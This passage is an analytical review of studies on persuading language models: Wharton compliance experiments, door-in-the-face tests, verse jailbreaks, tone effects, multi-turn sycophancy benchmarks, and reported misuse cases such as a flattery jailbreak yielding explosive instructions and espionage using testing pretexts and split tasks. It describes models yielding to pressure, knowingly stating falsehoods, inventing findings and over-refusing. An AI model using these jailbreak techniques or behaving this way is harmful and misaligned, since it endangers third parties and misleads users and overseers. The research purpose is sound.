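Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, used a more dramatic example, in which Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance with requests about one steroid rose from 6% to 66% when they came from a sister rather than a stranger. The result is real, but it comes from one of 126 combinations of model, substance and principle, and the 60-point rise is nearly three times the average for unity.

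### Averages and odds

Commitment accounts for 36 of the 110 percentage points gained across the seven techniques, about a third, but it is also the technique whose control prompt fits it least well. Without commitment, the average still rises by a clear 12 points, from about 34% to 46%.

Knowledge at Wharton also wrote that a persuasive prompt was enough to "more than double the odds" of compliance. The chance of compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%, a factor of about 1.45. Odds are a different quantity, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

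Control odds: 0.353 / 0.647 = 0.546

Treatment odds: 0.513 / 0.487 = 1.053

Odds ratio: 1.053 / 0.546 = 1.93

The odds therefore almost doubled. Taking the geometric mean of the seven principles' separate ratios gives a higher figure, about 2.1, largely because commitment has a ratio of 5.5. But the magazine used the phrase "double the odds" to restate the pooled percentages, for which it is slightly too high. Most readers will also take it to mean "twice as likely", which is much less accurate.

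### How much depends on the wording

The control prompts asked about the same six substances and contained no deliberate persuasion, yet their rates ranged from 19% to 57%. That 38-point gap is slightly wider than the largest rise from any principle. Some of the background the researchers treated as neutral evidently affected the models' responses. The control for social proof, for example, already placed the question in a university setting.

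Comparing each treatment with its own control partly solves this problem, because both prompts share the same background. Each rise in the table is therefore good evidence about one pair of prompts, but weaker evidence about the principle, because the researchers wrote only one pair per principle. Running that pair 18,000 times gives a very precise estimate for its wording but doesn't show how well another expression of authority or friendship would have worked. Meincke and colleagues warn against reading the results as a ranking of the principles.

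The commitment prompts are the least closely matched to their controls. The control is a request with nothing before it, while the treatment begins with a milder request and an answer to it. Jordan describes this answer as scripted, meaning the researchers supplied it. A user trying this in a live chat would first have to get the model to answer the milder request. The scripted answer also gives the model an example of compliance in its context window, so the experiment can't separate a tendency towards consistency from imitation of the example.

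An earlier exchange does not by itself raise compliance. Jordan tested the same version of GPT-5 mini with requests for critical opinions, and compliance fell from 46.0% to 11.5% when the model had first answered a harmless factual question on the topic. Jordan used different requests and stricter scoring, so the size of that fall can't be compared directly with the Wharton team's 33-point rise. But together the results suggest that what the model did in the earlier exchange matters more than whether there was one.

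The Wharton team also adjusted its wording for newer models. These models sometimes recognised a tactic as they reasoned, and one wrote "The user is trying to butter me up". Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that compliance drops sharply when this happens. The researchers had to be subtler, for instance by placing a sign of time pressure among dull technical details, so the 16-point average comes from partly disguised cues. Clumsy flattery would probably be less effective, though someone who kept adjusting the wording for one model and one request might do better.

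Meincke and Shapiro also told Dolan, without giving figures, that models were more likely to comply when told that a survey of people favoured doing something, but that citing a survey of AI systems had no effect. If this holds up, the models respond specifically to human approval rather than to any claim that a request is normal.

### The 2025 study

The *PNAS* experiment followed a smaller one. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, July 2025) reported 28,000 conversations with one model, GPT-4o mini. Half asked the model to insult the user and half asked how to make lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. Persuasion techniques raised average compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%, and this result made the idea of sweet-talking a chatbot widely known.

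The control prompts were an even bigger problem here. GPT-4o mini called the user a jerk in 18.8% of conversations when the request stood alone. In the control for social proof, the user said that only 8% of language models had complied in a study, which should have made compliance less likely, if anything. Instead, the model complied 90.4% of the time. Changing 8% to 92% raised this to 95.8%. Almost all of the increase over the bare request therefore came from wording that the two prompts shared, perhaps the mention of a study, rather than from the claim about what other models did.

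For lidocaine, the control rates ranged from 0.7% to 99.9%. The highest was the control for liking, which left praise almost no room to increase compliance, and the treatment rate was 99.6%. Authority raised compliance from 4.7% to 95.2%. Wharton's web page understated the effect of authority across both requests when it described the model as 65% more likely to comply. Average compliance rose from about 18% to about 84%, an increase of 65 percentage points, which made compliance more than four times as likely.

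The effect was smaller in further tests. When the researchers tried three more insults and two more drugs in another 70,000 conversations, the average rise in compliance fell from 39 percentage points to 28. They also tested all 49 combinations of the seven principles and seven requests on GPT-4o, a larger model. In 12 combinations GPT-4o complied every time without persuasion, and in 10 it never complied, even with persuasion. In the remaining 27, persuasion raised compliance from 23% to 33%.

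The 39-point rise of 2025 and the 16-point rise of 2026 don't establish that models have become harder to persuade, because the two experiments differ in too many respects. Knowledge at Wharton drew that conclusion from comparing them, and it may be right. The first experiment used one small model without reasoning and scored answers yes or no. The second used three models with reasoning switched on, counted partial answers, chose requests to which the models responded inconsistently, and used subtler cues. Because the second experiment didn't also test those models with reasoning switched off, we can't tell how much the reasoning contributed.

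Meincke and colleagues attribute the smaller rise to the older model and to the insult being an easier request. Their 2025 figures don't support the second reason very well, because persuasion raised compliance by 39 points for the insult and 38 for lidocaine. But lidocaine is an everyday medicine, so it may also have been an easy request compared with an opioid.

### Other techniques and larger models

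Researchers had classified persuasion techniques for use on language models before the Wharton team began. *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (2024) built a taxonomy from decades of social science, with forty techniques according to Jordan, and used it to automatically rewrite forbidden requests in persuasive language. The rewritten requests succeeded more than 92% of the time on Llama 2 7B Chat, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They also did better than algorithm-based attacks, and the more advanced models of the time were more susceptible.

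That work compared persuasion with other kinds of attack, while the Wharton team compared each persuasive prompt with a similar prompt that lacked the cue. The 92% measures how often the whole attack succeeded, not how much persuasion contributed, so it isn't comparable with the 51.3%. The models are also long obsolete. The taxonomy remains useful mainly as a list of techniques to test.

The door-in-the-face technique from the 2024 taxonomy fared badly, and Jordan suspected that the test had left out an essential part. The technique is to make a large request, have it refused, and then make a smaller one. In the original 1975 field experiment by Cialdini and colleagues, 50.0% of people agreed to the smaller request after refusing the larger one, compared with 16.7% of those who heard only the smaller one. The 2024 taxonomy put the technique into a single message, so the model had no chance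 to refuse the large request first.

Jordan had the models actually refuse. In August 2026 he sent nine of them 60 questions, each asking for one critical opinion about a kind of institution. The larger version asked the model to rank every institution of that kind, declare the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagreed. Two judge models from other companies scored every answer, and an answer counted only if both judged it fully compliant. The table gives the compliance rates for the smaller request:

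| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After refusing the larger request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% |
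| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% |

The technique more than doubled compliance in Claude Opus 5 and almost eliminated it in Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the two models had complied at similar rates when asked directly. Whether compliance rose or fell was not related to a model's size or age. It rose in four of Anthropic's five models but fell in the smallest, Haiku 4.5.

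This matters for the Wharton results because Haiku, mini and Flash are the three companies' smaller, cheaper lines. If Jordan had tested only the three models the Wharton team used, he would have found a fall of 16 points, a rise of 5 and a fall of 2, the last two too small to distinguish from chance. He would probably have concluded that the technique doesn't work on language models and missed a 36-point rise on Opus 5. Meincke and colleagues describe susceptibility to persuasion as "a property of LLMs as a class". Tests on three small models are not enough to support that claim, even though the results were consistent across all three.

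Jordan also tested whether the refused request had to be related to the smaller one. He had each model first refuse a large request on an unrelated topic. On all nine models, compliance was 0.7 to 22.8 points higher when the refused request was instead a larger version of the same thing. Backing down from a related request therefore seems to help on every model, as it does with people. But the models differed in how they responded to having just refused something. Compared with asking directly, the unrelated refusal raised compliance on Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 but significantly lowered it on five other models. On Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, that loss clearly outweighed the benefit of backing down.

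None of the 5,400 replies in the main door-in-the-face condition mentioned a persuasion tactic, and Jordan concludes that the falls did not come from models recognising the tactic. The models' private reasoning was not available, and it might have made me less sure of that conclusion, because the Wharton team found such remarks in private reasoning.

The technique also failed on a more realistic set of requests. Jordan took prompts from public safety tests that six of the models sometimes refused and sometimes answered, and found no reliable gain for any of the six. Opus 5, which had gained most in the main experiment, lost 13.3 points. Most of these prompts asked for something usable, such as instructions, code or a message to send, rather than an opinion. When Jordan had 265 of them rewritten as requests to explain the same topic, the models answered 263 of them every time. For these prompts,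 what the user asked for mattered far more than the order of asking.

Jordan's main result is limited by its 60 questions. They follow one template, a language model helped to write them, and they include only questions that Opus 5 had refused at least once. They are also fairly harmless, so the 36-point rise doesn't imply that Opus 5 would provide dangerous instructions in the same way.

### Smaller effects in medicine

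Two medical experiments offer evidence on whether some techniques are stronger than others. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) applied five persuasion tactics to models in simulated emergency-care consultations. The models gave way 35.1% to 39.3% of the time, depending on the tactic, and no two tactics differed significantly. Each rate has a margin of error of five or six percentage points, so the experiment could have missed modest differences, but it would have detected a gap like the one between commitment and liking in the Wharton results.

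*SycoEval-EM* infers that a model vulnerable to one form of pressure is generally vulnerable to all. Similar averages across techniques don't establish this by themselves, because one model might give way to citations and another to insistence. Jordan found that the same technique helps on one model and backfires on another, which is a reason to doubt the inference.

Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, with 20 models and about 10.1 million answers. They gave the models medical scenarios with four possible actions and an unsafe instruction, such as skipping a check or proceeding without consent. They paired the instruction with six kinds of social pressure, modelled on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, and worded each kind in three ways, so their results depend less on a single phrase than the Wharton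 team's do.

The pressure made little difference to how often the models chose a harmful action. Without an added safety reminder, they did so 14.3% of the time under neutral conditions and 16.0% under an order from a superior, the most effective of the six types of pressure. In scenarios adapted from real hospital discharge notes, the corresponding rates were 44.4% and 48.6%. A one-sentence reminder to verify or escalate unsafe choices made much more difference in those scenarios, lowering the average rate from 46.6% to 24.5%.

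These figures come from a preprint and contain an inconsistency. The overall rate without the reminder is 16.6%, higher than the rate for any of the conditions that supposedly make it up, so differences of a point or two deserve caution. Even so, no result comes close to a 16-point rise from social pressure. One possible reason is that the neutral version already contained the unsafe instruction, which put some pressure on the model to obey before the researchers added more. Another is that Omar and colleagues did not limit their scenarios to those on which the models' responses varied.

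### From compliance to harm

None of these experiments measured harm. The Wharton scale records how specific an answer is, not whether the procedure would work, so a confident but useless recipe could count as full compliance. A partial answer that names reagents might contain nothing that isn't already in a textbook. The experiments also don't show how many people would try these techniques, or whether a company's filters and account monitoring would stop them.

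A compliance rate per conversation also understates what a persistent user can do without any persuasion. Suppose a model grants a request 35.3% of the time, the pooled control rate. Somebody who asks twice, in two fresh conversations, has this chance of succeeding at least once:

1 − (1 − 0.353)² = 0.58

That is higher than the 51.3% for one persuasive attempt. When a model already responds this inconsistently to a request, persuasion saves the user some time but doesn't get them anything they couldn't have got without it.

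Persuasion would matter more for requests that a model almost always refuses, but there is no reason to expect the odds ratio of 1.93 to hold for them. If it did, a model that complied once in a thousand conversations would comply about twice in a thousand, which is still rare. The 2025 study found both a much larger effect and no effect. GPT-4o mini explained how to make lidocaine in 0.7% of conversations when asked directly and in all of them after it had answered a milder request. The larger GPT-4o refused every time, with or without persuasion, in ten of its 49 combinations.

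## Experiments with style and with long conversations

The Wharton experiments added one social cue at a time to a short exchange. Other researchers have rewritten the same request in a different style, or have continued the conversation for many turns. Style has had large effects on how often models refuse, but much smaller ones on how often they answer ordinary questions correctly.

### Harmful requests in verse

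In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) put dangerous requests into poems and sent them to 25 models from nine companies. They wrote twenty of the poems by hand, in English and Italian, and ended each with an explicit instruction. The models gave unsafe answers to 62% of these twenty on average, with GPT-5 nano giving none and Gemini 2.5 Pro giving them to all twenty. The researchers report no prose versions of these poems, so the 62% doesn't show how much the verse contributed.

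A larger experiment supplies that comparison. It used 1,200 harmful prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark published by the industry consortium MLCommons. Another model, DeepSeek R1, turned each prompt into verse, with five of the handwritten poems as examples of style. The table gives the share of answers that were unsafe:

| Developer | Prose | Verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 10% | 72% |
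| Mistral AI | 22% | 71% |
| Google | 9% | 66% |
| Qwen | 6% | 62% |
| Moonshot AI | 6% | 52% |
| Meta | 8% | 47% |
| xAI | 12% | 35% |
| OpenAI | 2% | 9% |
| Anthropic | 2% | 5% |
| All 25 models | 8% | 43% |

The rate rose in all twelve of the benchmark's harm categories and on 24 of the 25 models. It fell on Claude Haiku 4.5, from 2.3% to 0.6%. The figure in the paper's abstract, up to 18 times higher, fits Qwen3 Max (2.9% to 55.4%), but across all the models the rate was about five times higher.

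Three AI models scored the answers by majority vote, and people checked a sample of 600. All three models were also among those tested, and one, DeepSeek R1, had written the verse. An answer counted as unsafe if it gave working instructions or merely showed willingness to engage with a harmful request. The researchers sent each prompt only once. This matters little for an average over 1,200 prompts, but with twenty poems a single answer changes a model's score by five points.

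The experiment also changed more than style, because the poems use metaphor, which can hide the subject of a request as well as alter its tone. Bisconti and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet tell whether the metaphor, the metre, the odd vocabulary or the storytelling caused the result. None of these is a social cue like flattery or claimed authority. The result is therefore better evidence for gaps in safety training, which may include few harmful requests in verse, than for the idea that models defer to people as other people do.

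### Fear, flattery and hostility

Panda and Rai (2025), in *Say It Differently*, come closer to tone. They rewrote 512 harmful requests in eleven styles, including fearful, flattering, polite and threatening, and tried them on 16 models, most of them small or already old. GPT-4.1 judged the answers. The paper's headline is a rise of up to 57 percentage points in successful jailbreaks, but that figure appears to count a request as successful if any of the eleven styles worked, and to compare this with a single neutral attempt. Eleven attempts will usually beat one even if style has no effect. If every wording had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of eleven would succeed is:

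1 − 0.95¹¹ = 0.43

A single style worked no better on average than neutral wording, according to the paper's separate rates for each style. The ranking of the styles is more informative, since each had the same number of attempts. Fearful, curious and compassionate wording generally worked best, while scolding and passive-aggressive wording worked worst. Perhaps the models treated gentler requests as innocent. Or the rewriting may have softened what the requests asked for, which would make them easier to answer and the answers less harmful.

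### Politeness, threats and tips

Experiments on accuracy have found much smaller effects. Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, gave GPT-4o fifty multiple-choice questions, adding an opening phrase that ranged from very polite to very rude. Over ten runs, accuracy averaged 80.8% with the politest phrases and 84.8% with the rudest, a difference of two questions in fifty. Their significance tests compared repeated runs of the same questions, so they support a real difference on those fifty questions but can't establish that rudeness would help on others.

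A larger test mostly found the opposite. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applied phrases from that study to 1,446 questions in six subjects, with ten runs per question. The models tested were GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. Very rude wording usually gave slightly lower accuracy than neutral or very polite wording, but only four of the 54 comparisons by subject and model were statistically significant, and none of those four differences was larger than 3.3 points. If tone made no difference, one would expect about three significant results by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

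Politeness may affect the quality of an answer more than its correctness. In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) scored 22,500 answers from five models in English, Hindi and Spanish on eight qualities, such as clarity, depth and readability. They also varied whether the earlier conversation was polite or rude. Polite prompts raised average quality by up to 11%, but the best style depended on the language and the model. Courteous or direct wording worked best in English, deferential wording in Hindi and assertive wording in Spanish.

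Users also advise each other to threaten a model or promise it money. *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested eight such additions to prompts, including a trillion-dollar tip, a threat to kick a puppy and a story about a mother's cancer treatment. Five models answered 198 doctoral-level science questions and 100 engineering questions, with 25 runs per question for each wording. The additions had no meaningful effect overall. The cancer story raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's engineering score by nearly ten points but had no comparable effect elsewhere. An email threatening to shut the model down lowered the scores of some Gemini models because they replied to the email instead of answering the question.

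The same team reports that changing the wording could raise or lower accuracy on a single question by as much as 36 percentage points, and that there was no way to predict which questions would be affected. Some of these swings are probably noise, because the team compared hundreds of questions under eight wordings. When a model answers a question correctly about half the time, the difference in accuracy between two sets of 25 runs has a standard error of about 14 points.

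### Why tone may affect refusals but not accuracy

The right answer to a multiple-choice question doesn't depend on who asks it. Polite and rude users presumably both want that answer, and flattery can't make a model know chemistry it never learned. But whether to help with a risky request depends partly on who is asking and why, and tone is some evidence about both.

The persona formula makes the difference clearer. In the earlier invented example, one friendly remark raised compliance by moving the cautious and obliging personas' weights from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4. Suppose now that both personas would answer a biology question correctly 80% of the time. Accuracy before and after the remark is then:

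Before: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.8

After: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.8

The conversation has changed which persona is likely to answer, but not how likely the answer is to be right.

Part of the contrast may come from the choice of questions. The 2026 Wharton persuasion experiment deliberately used requests that models answered inconsistently, where a small influence can change the outcome. Accuracy benchmarks include many questions that a model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. None of these studies measured refusals and accuracy in the same model with the same cues, so this explanation is untested.

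It predicts an exception when the user's words favour a wrong answer. Tone should then affect accuracy, because pleasing the user conflicts with being right. Experiments with long arguments create this conflict.

### Pressure over many turns

Early tests of whether a model would hold its position were short. The FlipFlop experiment of 2024 challenged the model's answer once, and SYCON-Bench, from 2025, used five-turn conversations with prewritten objections. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) extended the argument to 25 turns, each consisting of a user message and a reply. Claude Sonnet 5 played a confident but mistaken user who read each reply and wrote a new argument in one colloquial sentence. It could choose among 24 tactics, most of them recognised fallacies, but could not feign agreement or give way.

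The conversations began with 100 questions that assumed a false fact and 100 that assumed a stereotype. A model "collapsed" when it stated the false fact or stereotype as a general truth in its own voice. The table gives the share of conversations in which this had happened by the fifth and the twenty-fifth turn:

| Model | False facts, 5 turns | False facts, 25 turns | Stereotypes, 5 turns | Stereotypes, 25 turns |
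|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for false facts include two to eight questions per model on which the first reply never gave the correct fact. On the stereotypes, all four models took the right position in all 100 first replies, so a single-message test would have given them perfect scores.

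These percentages can only rise with more turns, because each conversation ended at its first collapse. They don't by themselves establish that sustained pressure makes a model more likely to collapse. Claude Sonnet 5 collapsed on 42 of the 100 false facts in the first five turns, 20 of the remaining 58 in the next five, and two of the last 28 in the final five. Its risk per turn fell as the conversation went on, probably because the remaining facts were the ones on which it was least likely to collapse. Gemini 3.1 Pro looks more like a model giving way under accumulated pressure, since it collapsed on 42 of its remaining 49 facts between turns six and ten. To separate the effect of accumulated pressure from that of repeated chances, researchers would have to spread the same number of challenges over several fresh conversations and compare the totals.

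In one conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro explained correctly that sensors at traffic lights detect metal, while the user insisted that they weigh cars. The model agreed with the user at turn 12. In its written reasoning for that turn, it described agreeing as a lie and planned to add a corrective note, but the reply left the note out. Across the models whose reasoning Tang and colleagues could read, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the collapses they analysed. In those cases the models had evidently not lost the information. It is harder to establish why they left it out, since a model's written reasoning need not contain everything that determined its reply.

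A weaker reply followed 44.3% of the turns that used emotional appeals, compared with 21.6% of those that used plain disagreement. But the simulated user chose its own tactics and may have turned to emotion when the model's replies were already weakening. Assigning tactics at random would have given a cleaner comparison.

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, criticise this kind of test as a near-continuous cross-examination and use a gentler one. A simulated user brings an everyday problem, such as a complaint about a colleague, and presses for a favoured answer over five messages. The team tested each model on 390 scenarios designed to provoke sycophancy. Grok 4.6 had the lowest failure rate, at 26.2%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 27.4%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 64.4%. These rates are for difficult conversations, because the team built two versions of each scenario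 and preferred the one on which another model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, failed.

Of the failures that the judge cited, 94% came after the first reply. If failures had been spread evenly over the five replies, 80% would have come after the first, so they were concentrated in later replies, but less sharply than a reader might infer from the 94% alone. Pulipaka and colleagues also distinguish yielding to pressure from changing an opinion because the user has supplied new evidence. Many earlier tests counted the two as the same thing.

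Both benchmarks measure sycophancy, not compliance with forbidden requests. Red-teamers trying to elicit forbidden content often use gradual escalation, starting a conversation with harmless requests and moving towards the forbidden one.

### Human testers and automated ones

Neither benchmark used human users, and a single-message test doesn't react to the model's replies. An experiment on DeepSeek V4 Pro partly shows how much that omits. By turn five, the model had collapsed on 20% of the false facts with SYCON-Bench's fixed script, and on 50% with a simulated user who responded to each reply. Replacing that simulated user with the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 lowered the collapse rate at turn 25 from 92% to 75%. A skilled person might do better than either simulated user, but a bored or inexperienced one might well do worse.

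In the poetry study, handwritten poems succeeded 62% of the time and machine-written ones 43%, but the two sets contained different requests, so these figures don't show whether people or software did better. A fair comparison would give human and automated testers the same requests, the same number of messages and the same number of fresh starts. Otherwise a person who keeps trying all afternoon will look more skilful than a program that gets one attempt.

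### Drift and deliberate steering

The work on the assistant axis found that a long conversation can change a model's behaviour without anyone intending it. The mistaken users in *SPINE* fall somewhere between such drift and deliberate steering, because they want the model to agree with them but sincerely believe what they say.

A transcript seldom reveals what its user intended, but an experiment can assign the intention in advance. Three versions of the same test would separate drift from steering. In the first, the model receives a borderline request at the start of a conversation. In the second, the same request follows a long ordinary conversation with a user who has no hidden aim. In the third, it follows an equally long conversation with a user told to loosen the model's restraint. A rise in compliance from the first version to the second measures drift, and any further rise in the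 third measures steering. An ordinary conversation could also lower compliance. In Jordan's experiment, one harmless question beforehand made all nine models less likely to comply.

The subject of the ordinary conversation must also be chosen carefully, because a chat about programming and a chat about grief may affect the model differently. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) uses a simpler version of the same idea. It applies identical pressure either in the same message as the question or in a second message, after the model has answered. It keeps only questions that the model answers correctly without pressure, so that wrong answers caused by ignorance aren't counted as sycophancy.

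### Building a sound test

Good controls have to match how a request is disguised as well as the request itself. For verse, that would mean writing each prompt in four versions: plain prose, prose with metaphors, verse in plain words, and verse with the same metaphors. If metaphorical prose worked as often as metaphorical verse, the verse form would be irrelevant. Tests of flattery or fear need equally careful controls and several wordings of each cue.

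Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, found that small changes in prompting and in the method of evaluation could produce dramatically different results from the same model. Repeated runs even out the chance variation in a model's answers, but they can't make up for a small set of questions. Suppose that researchers test a cue on n questions, running each question r times with the cue and r times without it. The standard error of the average effect is roughly:

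SE = √(b²/n + w²/(n × r))

Here b measures how much the true effect differs from question to question, and w measures the random variation between runs. More runs per question reduce only the second term. If b is 20 points and w is 60, then fifty questions with 100 runs each give a standard error of 2.95 points. Five hundred questions with one run each give 2.83 points with a tenth as many runs in total.

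The scoring needs several raters who don't know which version of the prompt produced an answer, and no model should judge its own replies. In *SPINE*, Claude Sonnet 5 was the simulated user, the judge and one of the models tested, although a human rater agreed with its verdicts on 88 of 100 sampled turns. Human ratings aren't a perfect standard either. In *FIGS*, people agreed only moderately on sycophancy, at 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

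Raters also need to record more than a yes or no. One model tested in *SPINE* never endorsed a stereotype about a nationality but advised the user to act as if everyone in that country were out to get them. By the benchmark's main measure, the model had resisted the user's pressure. The researchers caught the advice because they had asked the judge to record discriminatory recommendations separately.

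A harmless proxy task lets researchers publish everything. Bisconti and colleagues withheld their dangerous poems and printed only a stand-in about a baker and a cake. That was responsible, but it prevents others from repeating the handwritten part of the study. Researchers could instead tell a model to guard an invented password and measure how often each style extracts it. Success would be unambiguous, and nobody could misuse the prompts. But models may reveal an invented password more readily than instructions for a weapon, so a proxy is better for comparing styles than for estimating danger.

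Finally, a test needs to measure over-refusal separately. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) scores compliance both on harmful requests and on "pseudo-harmful" ones, which only look dangerous. The poetry study had no harmless poems. Claude Haiku 4.5's 0.6% could therefore mean that the model recognised the harmful requests in the verse, or that it refuses strange verse of any kind. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that smaller models may refuse when a prompt confuses them. *FIGS* found a similar problem with warmth. An instruction to put accuracy first cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy failures from 64.4% to 7.4%. But in the scenarios that tested empathy, the model ignored or misrepresented what users had confided, or overrode their choices, in 41.8% of conversations, up from 5.5% without the instruction.

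## Reported cases of people talking models out of their rules

In the cases below, testers, extortionists, spies and propagandists got models to do things that the developers had meant them to refuse. The cases are useful because most of these people had something to gain and all of them chose their own methods. But it is hard to tell how much of the result came from what they told the model. An experimenter could test this by sending the same request with and without a compliment, for example, but nobody did that in these cases.

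Nearly all the cases involve Claude, partly because Anthropic publishes long reports on the misuse of its models. We therefore can't conclude that Claude is easier to talk out of its rules than competing models are.

### Praise and false doubt

In *Hackers are learning to exploit chatbot ‘personalities’*, a column for The Verge, Hart (2026) describes how jailbreaks have changed. Early ones often bluntly told the chatbot to disregard its instructions or drew it into a silly game. Some users had ChatGPT play a rogue AI with no rules, while others asked a chatbot to play a grandmother whose bedtime stories explained how to make napalm. Companies soon blocked the obvious versions. Hart writes that newer attackers coax and flatter chatbots, and rely more on social intuition than on technical skill.

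Mindgard's *Claude eagerly offers instructions to make explosives used in terrorist attacks*, which the AI-testing company posted on 5 May 2026, describes a conversation of about 25 turns that its tester held with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in February. The tester began by asking which words the model could not say, then praised its skill and self-awareness, deferred to its wishes, and falsely told it that its replies had not come through. Claude responded by producing more and worse material to find out what would get through. The tester also mentioned having somewhere else to be but stayed, and in its visible reasoning Claude treated this as a sacrifice for its sake.

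In Cialdini's terms, the praise relies on liking, the sacrificed time on reciprocity and the threatened departure on scarcity. The false doubt doesn't match any of his seven principles, and none of the Wharton experiments tested it. Mindgard reports that, by the end, Claude had written destructive malicious code and step-by-step instructions for an explosive that terrorists have used.

Mindgard stresses that the tester never asked for any of this, but that is true only in the narrow sense that the tester avoided typing the forbidden words. Claude proposed a list of its own limits to explore, and one item mentioned malicious code and weapons. The tester chose that item twice and encouraged longer answers. Choosing from a list is still a request, and there is little doubt that the tester was steering the conversation. Avoiding the forbidden words could still matter to a classifier that reads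 only the user's messages.

Mindgard blames Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a document on the model's character and values, because it describes Claude as deserving respectful treatment. The company did not test this explanation, and its own earlier work is evidence against it. The same tester had found that xAI's Grok, which Anthropic's constitution does not govern, also offered a menu of illegal material once it had revealed its system prompt. Research on the assistant axis suggests another possible explanation. Lu and colleagues found that demanding that a model reflect on its own nature moved it away from its usual character, and this conversation was almost entirely about Claude's nature. But they studied other models, so this explanation is also a guess.

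In the reasoning that Mindgard printed, Claude described the user as very deferential and the requests as legitimate research, but it did not treat the deference as a tactic.

All this comes from one conversation with one model. Mindgard doesn't report how many other approaches failed, or whether a chemist checked the instructions. It also sells testing, and it ends its post by arguing that businesses need to test their AI systems continuously. By its own timeline, the company waited ten weeks before emailing Anthropic on 17 April. It received a reply about appealing an account ban, which it had not asked about. It wrote back the same day and again on 22 April, but the timeline lists no substantive answer from Anthropic before publication.

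### Pretexts of authorised testing

Criminals seem to have used less charm. In each of the three crimes below, the attacker claimed to have permission. The attackers whose logs Cisco Talos read had also mostly claimed permission. Security firms break into computer systems with their customers' consent every day, using many of the same methods as criminals. A model that refused all such work would be useless to these firms, and it has no way to check with the customer.

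Anthropic adopted the phrase "vibe hacking", in the sense of hacking run by an AI agent, for an extortion case in 2025. It reports that one criminal, using its coding agent Claude Code, potentially affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. In the ransom notes, the criminal demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, although Anthropic also mentions demands above $500,000. It doesn't report how many victims paid.

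The criminal claimed to test networks under official support contracts. He kept this cover story in a preference file, so the agent received it with every interaction. But the same file also set out attack methods and an order of priority for targets, and the agent went on to estimate what the stolen data was worth, propose ways to profit from it and write the ransom notes. The cover story might explain why the agent began, but not why it helped with blackmail, since an honest tester would not threaten to publish a client's salaries.

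Anthropic does not explain why Claude continued, and its account mentions no refusals. Wei and colleagues suggest that a model that has begun to comply will probably carry on. Claude may have continued for that reason or, more simply, because the safeguards against this kind of work were weak at the time. The documents Anthropic reproduces can't show which explanation is right, because the company labels them as simulated.

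Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a larger operation, which the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were using it for defensive tests. Anthropic calls this role-play "the key" to getting Claude to take part.

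The operators also used a method that involved no persuasion. Their software split each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude, so that each task looked legitimate by itself. An instance given one routine task without the context has little reason to refuse, whoever the user claims to be. It's therefore unclear how much the role-play added, although Anthropic evidently thinks it added a lot.

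The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. It estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one of Anthropic's examples, the agent worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. The operators had to check the agent's results because it exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting login details that did not work.

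The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems, and the company banned the accounts it found over the following ten days. The pretext helped the group get past the model's trained refusals but did not hide them from the company's monitoring. A persuasion experiment that records only the model's answer would not show this difference.

Outsiders can't check much of the account. Anthropic doesn't name the targets, publish the conversations or give its grounds for blaming China. It also could see only the group's use of Claude. The company's interests in the case conflict, too. It is embarrassing that a spy ring used its product, but Anthropic also cites the case as a reason for security teams to adopt AI.

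### The Mexican government breach

An outside company, Gambit Security, found the conversations from the third crime. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), its researchers were testing new ways of watching hackers online when they came across publicly accessible evidence of several attacks, including long exchanges with Claude about breaking into Mexican government systems. The attacker had told Claude that the work was for a bug bounty, a reward organisations pay people for finding flaws in their systems.

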